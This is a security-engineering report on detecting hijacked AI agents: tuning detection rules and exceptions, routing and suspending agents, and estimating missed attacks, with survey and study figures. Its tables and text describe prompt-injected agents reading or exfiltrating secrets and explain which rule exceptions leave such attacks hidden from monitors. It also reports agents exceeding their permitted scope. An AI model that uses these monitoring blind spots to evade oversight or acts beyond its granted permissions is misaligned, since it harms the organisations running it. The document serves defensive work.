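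Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft later reported that an intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Customers could find strange queries from a trusted application in their own logs, but the theft that enabled those queries took place on Salesloft's systems, where customers had no logs to check.

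## Tuning rules without hiding attacks

Salesloft's customers had approved Drift, so the intruders' queries appeared to come from a trusted app. A security team creates a similar blind spot if it exempts an approved agent from every rule the agent keeps triggering.

### From a draft to a silent run

Suppose a company wants a rule that detects when an agent reads a production secret its task doesn't need. Before writing the rule, the team should list the attacks it must catch and the ones it leaves to other rules. It must catch a support agent that follows instructions in a planted ticket and reads a cloud key. If a thief uses the key from another network a week later, the `new_origin` rule should catch that.

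It helps to carry out the attack before deciding what to look for. Elastic (2025) staged two attacks exploiting a flaw in Linux printing software, one that opened a reverse shell using programs already on the machine and one that downloaded and ran a remote program. Its researchers then used the resulting process and command logs to plan their detection.

Next, the team runs the rule silently, so that it records hits without alerting anyone. An analyst should still look through the hits every day, because one of them may be a real attack. A two-week silent run covers most daily work, but it can miss jobs that run only at the end of the month.

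In this invented example, the silent run produces 400 hits, 340 of them from one deployment agent. In 330 of those, the agent fetched a token during a release. That token gives access to the company's container registry, from which its servers download programs. In the other ten, the agent read a different secret or read the token outside a release. An analyst who gave all 340 hits the same label would overlook those ten.

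The remaining 60 hits come from other agents. Analysts label three as real problems, 50 as harmless and seven as unresolved. They also find good explanations for the deployment agent's ten odd reads. The rule's precision is therefore between 0.75% (3 of 400) and 2.5% (10 of 400), depending on how many of the unresolved hits are real problems.

### Two exceptions for the deployment agent

The team could exempt the agent entirely. It could also write an exception that covers only the reads it has explained:

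```
exception to secret_read:
  identity:     agent-deploy, with a credential issued for this session
  task type:    release, as recorded by the build system
  secret:       prod/registry-token
  destination:  the company's container registry
  expires:      31 December 2026, unless the release team renews it
```

| Version of the rule | Alerts in two weeks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | 400 | 0.75% to 2.5% |
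| Narrow exception | 70 | 4.3% to 14.3% |
| Whole agent exempt | 60 | 5% to 16.7% |

Exempting the whole agent gives the best precision, which is why precision is a poor guide to choosing an exception. The narrow version costs the team ten more alerts in two weeks, or less than one a day. In return, it keeps the rule working against several attacks:

| Attack | Whole agent exempt | Narrow exception |
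|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent read the billing database's password | Hidden | Alert, because the secret differs |
| A thief reads the registry token through the agent's account, outside any release | Hidden | Alert, because no release is under way |
| A hijacked agent reads the token during a release and sends it to an outside server | Hidden | Alert, because the destination differs |
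| An intruder takes over the agent's account after the company has retired it | Hidden | Alert, once the exception has expired |
| A hijacked agent uses the token during a release to upload a tampered program to the registry | Hidden | Hidden |
| An intruder who controls the build system starts a false release | Hidden | Hidden |

The last two attacks need other controls, such as a registry that refuses programs without a valid signature. A signature won't help if the intruder can also make the build system sign the program.

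The task type has to come from the build system because a hijacked model could describe any task as a release. The destination is harder to check because the agent reads the token before using it. The software has to hold the alert until the session ends, unless the session contacts an unlisted address, which should raise the alert immediately.

Expiry dates matter because companies often forget old agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January and found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

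Narrow exceptions can remove a lot of noise without exempting a whole agent. In a March update, Elastic (2026) added narrow exclusions to four of its rules for AI tools. One removed 74% of the noise from the rule on sensitive files, apparently by leaving out files that hold the tools' local state. Another removed 99% of the noise from a rule on programs started by the agent OpenClaw, by excluding the network commands `ip` and `arp`. These percentages measure only the alerts that disappeared. An intruder exploring a network might also run `ip` and `arp`, so even this exclusion could hide an attack.

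HawkinsOperations, a security practitioner's site, describes an exception for Codex's helper programs in a rule on unusual programs starting PowerShell. The site claims that a malicious program would not match the exception. That may be true of malware elsewhere on the machine, but a hijacked Codex would start PowerShell through the same helpers and would therefore match. Some of the exception's patterns also have wildcards at both ends, so a program with `codex-command-runner` anywhere in its path would match too, unless another condition prevents it.

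### Replaying attacks and releasing the rule

After each change, the team should run the rule over recordings of known attacks. The support session described earlier is a good test, since `secret_read` must still fire when the agent opens the file containing the `deploy-bot` key. If a new exception silences that alert, the team should reject the exception, however much noise it removes.

A replay tests the rule's logic but not the logging. If an update renames the field that holds a tool's arguments, the old recordings still contain the old name, so the rule passes the replay and then misses every live attack. Before release, the team should also stage at least one attack on the running system and check that the alert reaches the right person.

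The live test is worth repeating whenever the model, its prompt or its tools change. A new model may fetch secrets in a different order. A new prompt may give the agent tasks that aren't on the rule's list, and a new tool may read secrets through a service that the team doesn't log. Dehghantanha recommends adding attack tests to the automated checks that developers run before a release, so that a change that weakens a defence fails them. The survey also notes that progress is difficult to measure when both the model and its defences keep changing.

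### Grouping alerts and choosing who sees them

A single attack can set off many rules, and an analyst should receive it as one case. It is best to group alerts by session label, which would bring together all four alerts from the support session. If there is no label, the team can group them by machine or credential.

Elastic sells a rule that groups alerts by machine and asks a language model whether they form an attack. Grouping by machine was useful in the unresolved Mac case from July, where Elastic's analysts followed two separate leads, a web domain's poor reputation and endpoint alerts, to the same laptop. But grouping by machine would mix unrelated sessions on a server that runs dozens of agents. No single grouping catches agents that pass credentials to one another, so the team still needs the searches across sessions described earlier.

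Each case then goes to one of four places:

| Route | When it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend automatically, then page | Harm may be complete before anyone responds, and harmless causes are very rare | An agent logs in with a decoy credential; its token appears on an unknown network with no matching request from its host |
| Page someone now | The harm may be serious, but a person should decide | An agent's account becomes an administrator without a change request |
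| Queue | The activity is usually harmless, but somebody should check | An agent reads a secret that its type of task doesn't need |
| Log only | The event is useful only alongside other evidence | A read covered by an exception; a malformed command |

An exception should move a hit to the log rather than delete it. Analysts then don't have to review the 330 explained reads, but investigators can still find them if the registry token turns up in the wrong place. An analyst who closes a case should note which activity the explanation covers. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff apparently attributed activity to a known test that could not account for all of it.

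### When software should suspend an agent

Automatic suspension makes sense for only a few signals, such as the two in the table. An agent that switches off its own logging outside an approved update is another good candidate, since the team could lose evidence by waiting.

The team also has to decide what to suspend. Pausing a session stops a hijacked agent but not a thief who has copied its token. Revoking the token stops the thief if the systems that accept it check for revocation. But if forty agents share an account, revoking its credential stops all forty. With a separate credential for each session, the team can cut off one session and leave the rest running.

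A wrong suspension costs little if it is short. In the earlier example, a brief pause costs $100 and a shutdown costs $2,000. At those prices, pausing on every decoy login would waste about $100 a day. Pausing on every alert from the general detector would waste about $100,000 a day, and shutting the agents down on each of those alerts would waste $2 million a day.

Interrupting some agents is much more disruptive than average. If software stops a deployment agent halfway through a release, half the company's servers may be on the new version and half on the old one. It is safer to hold the agent's next privileged call, keep its state and let the release team finish or undo the work.

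An attacker who knows that a decoy login triggers automatic suspension could also halt customer support by planting text that sends support agents to the decoy. The team should therefore limit how many sessions the software can suspend before a person has to approve any more.

Vendors now sell enforcement of this kind. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) describes software, launched in September, that finds a company's agents and shuts down any that its security team hasn't approved. CrowdStrike (2026) calls this "runtime enforcement". An approval check will stop unregistered agents, including useful ones, but it won't by itself stop an approved agent that is following planted instructions.

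#### What organisations do now

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks agent actions that exceed the agent's permitted scope. Another 38% require human approval, and 24% require logging. The survey announcement doesn't say what the other 27% do.

An agent can exceed its scope without being compromised, so the 11% is less alarming than it may look. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey found that agents occasionally or sometimes exceed their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Blocking every out-of-scope action would interrupt a lot of harmless work, although it could also expose badly written permissions.

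Relying on the log is harder to defend. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the report on the first survey, says that 59% of organisations mostly monitor their agents periodically. In the second survey, 58% said that detection and response take at least five hours, while the support agent needed 89 seconds.

Respondents were describing their own organisations, and some may have been too generous. In the first survey, 68% said they were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

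### Estimating attacks that nobody noticed

Precision is fairly easy to measure because analysts examine the alerts, but recall is harder because a missed attack produces no alert. Teams can estimate recall in several ways, but each covers only part of the problem.

A team can check whether its tuned rules still catch attacks by planting test attacks. If it stages 30 and the rules catch 27, the measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. The team can also time its response, because it knows exactly when each planted attack began. Dehghantanha lists time-to-contain among the measures that organisations should track.

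The 90% applies only to attacks like those the team staged. If the same people write the rules and the tests, they will probably overlook the same things in both, so someone else should design some of the attacks. Each test also needs a secret identifier that responders can check, or they could mistake a real intrusion for an exercise.

A team can also review a random sample of sessions that set off no alert, which works well for finding common problems. If an agent exceeded its task in 5% of those sessions, reviewing 300 would probably turn up about 15 of them.

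It works badly for rare attacks. In the earlier example, the detector missed one compromised session a day among about 99,000 silent ones. A random review of 300 sessions would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. When a review of *n* random sessions finds nothing, a common approximation gives the 95% upper limit on the true share:

`upper limit ≈ 3 / n`

For 300 sessions the limit is 1%, which still allows 990 missed compromises a day. The team can do better by reviewing only silent sessions that contain a privileged call. If there are 2,000 of those, the limit from the same 300 reviews would be about 20 missed compromises among them. Both limits assume that the reviewer would recognise a compromise.

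After an incident, investigators can search old logs for details it revealed, such as the attacker's server, a phrase from the planted text or the hash of a changed tool description. This can find attacks that every rule missed and show how long they went on, but only if the logs recorded those details. Elastic doesn't record prompts in its logs of its Cursor agents (van der Meulen, 2026), so a search of those logs would miss a planted phrase that appeared only in a prompt.

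Old logs provide little evidence about attacks unrelated to the incident. An empty result may also mean that the company has deleted the relevant records, or that the attacker used different wording each time.

### Can models reduce the load?

Teams increasingly use software to sort alerts before an analyst sees them. Although the published results look impressive, they don't yet show that this software can safely close alerts about agents.

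In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested fixed sorting rules on an AI system that audits company documents. The system made 220 runs over invented documents, 100 of which contained a planted accounting error. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the rules sent 243 (2.3%) to people and the rest to automated tracking.

However, 220 of those 243 findings had the same trivial cause. The simulator had counted hidden macOS files as documents, so one monitor reported missing documents in every run. A person would have had something to review in all 220 runs, nearly always this artefact. Meanwhile, a real defect made the system treat every document as an invoice, and the rules sent all 10,057 findings from that defect to automated tracking.

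The planted errors made no detectable difference to which monitors fired because, according to Boston and colleagues, the system's larger defects hid them. Security teams should therefore turn a finding repeated in every session into one repair job, and they can use planted cases to reveal when monitoring misses problems.

The 43-fold reduction doesn't carry over to security, because the test contained no attacks and the severity of a finding depended on which monitor had produced it. If an attacker set off only low-severity monitors, the findings would never reach a person.

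*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) tested three small language models on suspicious logins. It compared them with Wazuh, which matches events against written rules, and with OpenSearch's anomaly detector, which looks for statistical changes. The test used 75 scenarios from a laboratory network, 51 of them anomalous.

| Detector | Anomalies caught, of 51 | Normal scenarios flagged, of 24 |
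|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 0 |

Llama also caught 16 of the 20 least obvious anomalies, while Wazuh caught four. But the models had an easier job because they read written summaries, such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP", while Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from the logs. Whoever wrote that summary had already picked out the relevant events and connected them. The models also received a list of seven suspicious signs, several of which resemble the characteristics that Henshaw and Karmakar used to label the scenarios.

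Some of those signs, such as extremely fast actions, evenly timed retries and activity without the breaks a person would take, would be useless for internal agents because they are normal for software. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Llama flagged two of 24 normal scenarios, or 8.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 27%. At 8.3%, an organisation with 100,000 harmless sessions a day would get about 8,300 false alerts a day.

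GPT-OSS answered in the required format for only 22 of the 75 scenarios, though 21 of those answers were correct. Two repeat tests produced 29 usable answers each. Henshaw and Karmakar counted an unusable answer about an anomaly as a miss, which is fair because a live system might drop the alert, and sending the alert to a person would be safer.

Vendors' own figures are mostly about speed. Elastic (2026) reports that its internal security team cut a 30-minute investigation to under three minutes by having AI agents assemble each case. Fixed database queries close the obvious false positives first, so no model has to run on them. The saving may be real, but investigation time doesn't show how many attacks the system closes by mistake. Intezer's figure of 81.7% of alerts closed without an analyst has the same limitation.

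A team that uses a sorter should therefore test it like a rule, by sending planted attacks through it and having people review a random sample of the alerts it closes.
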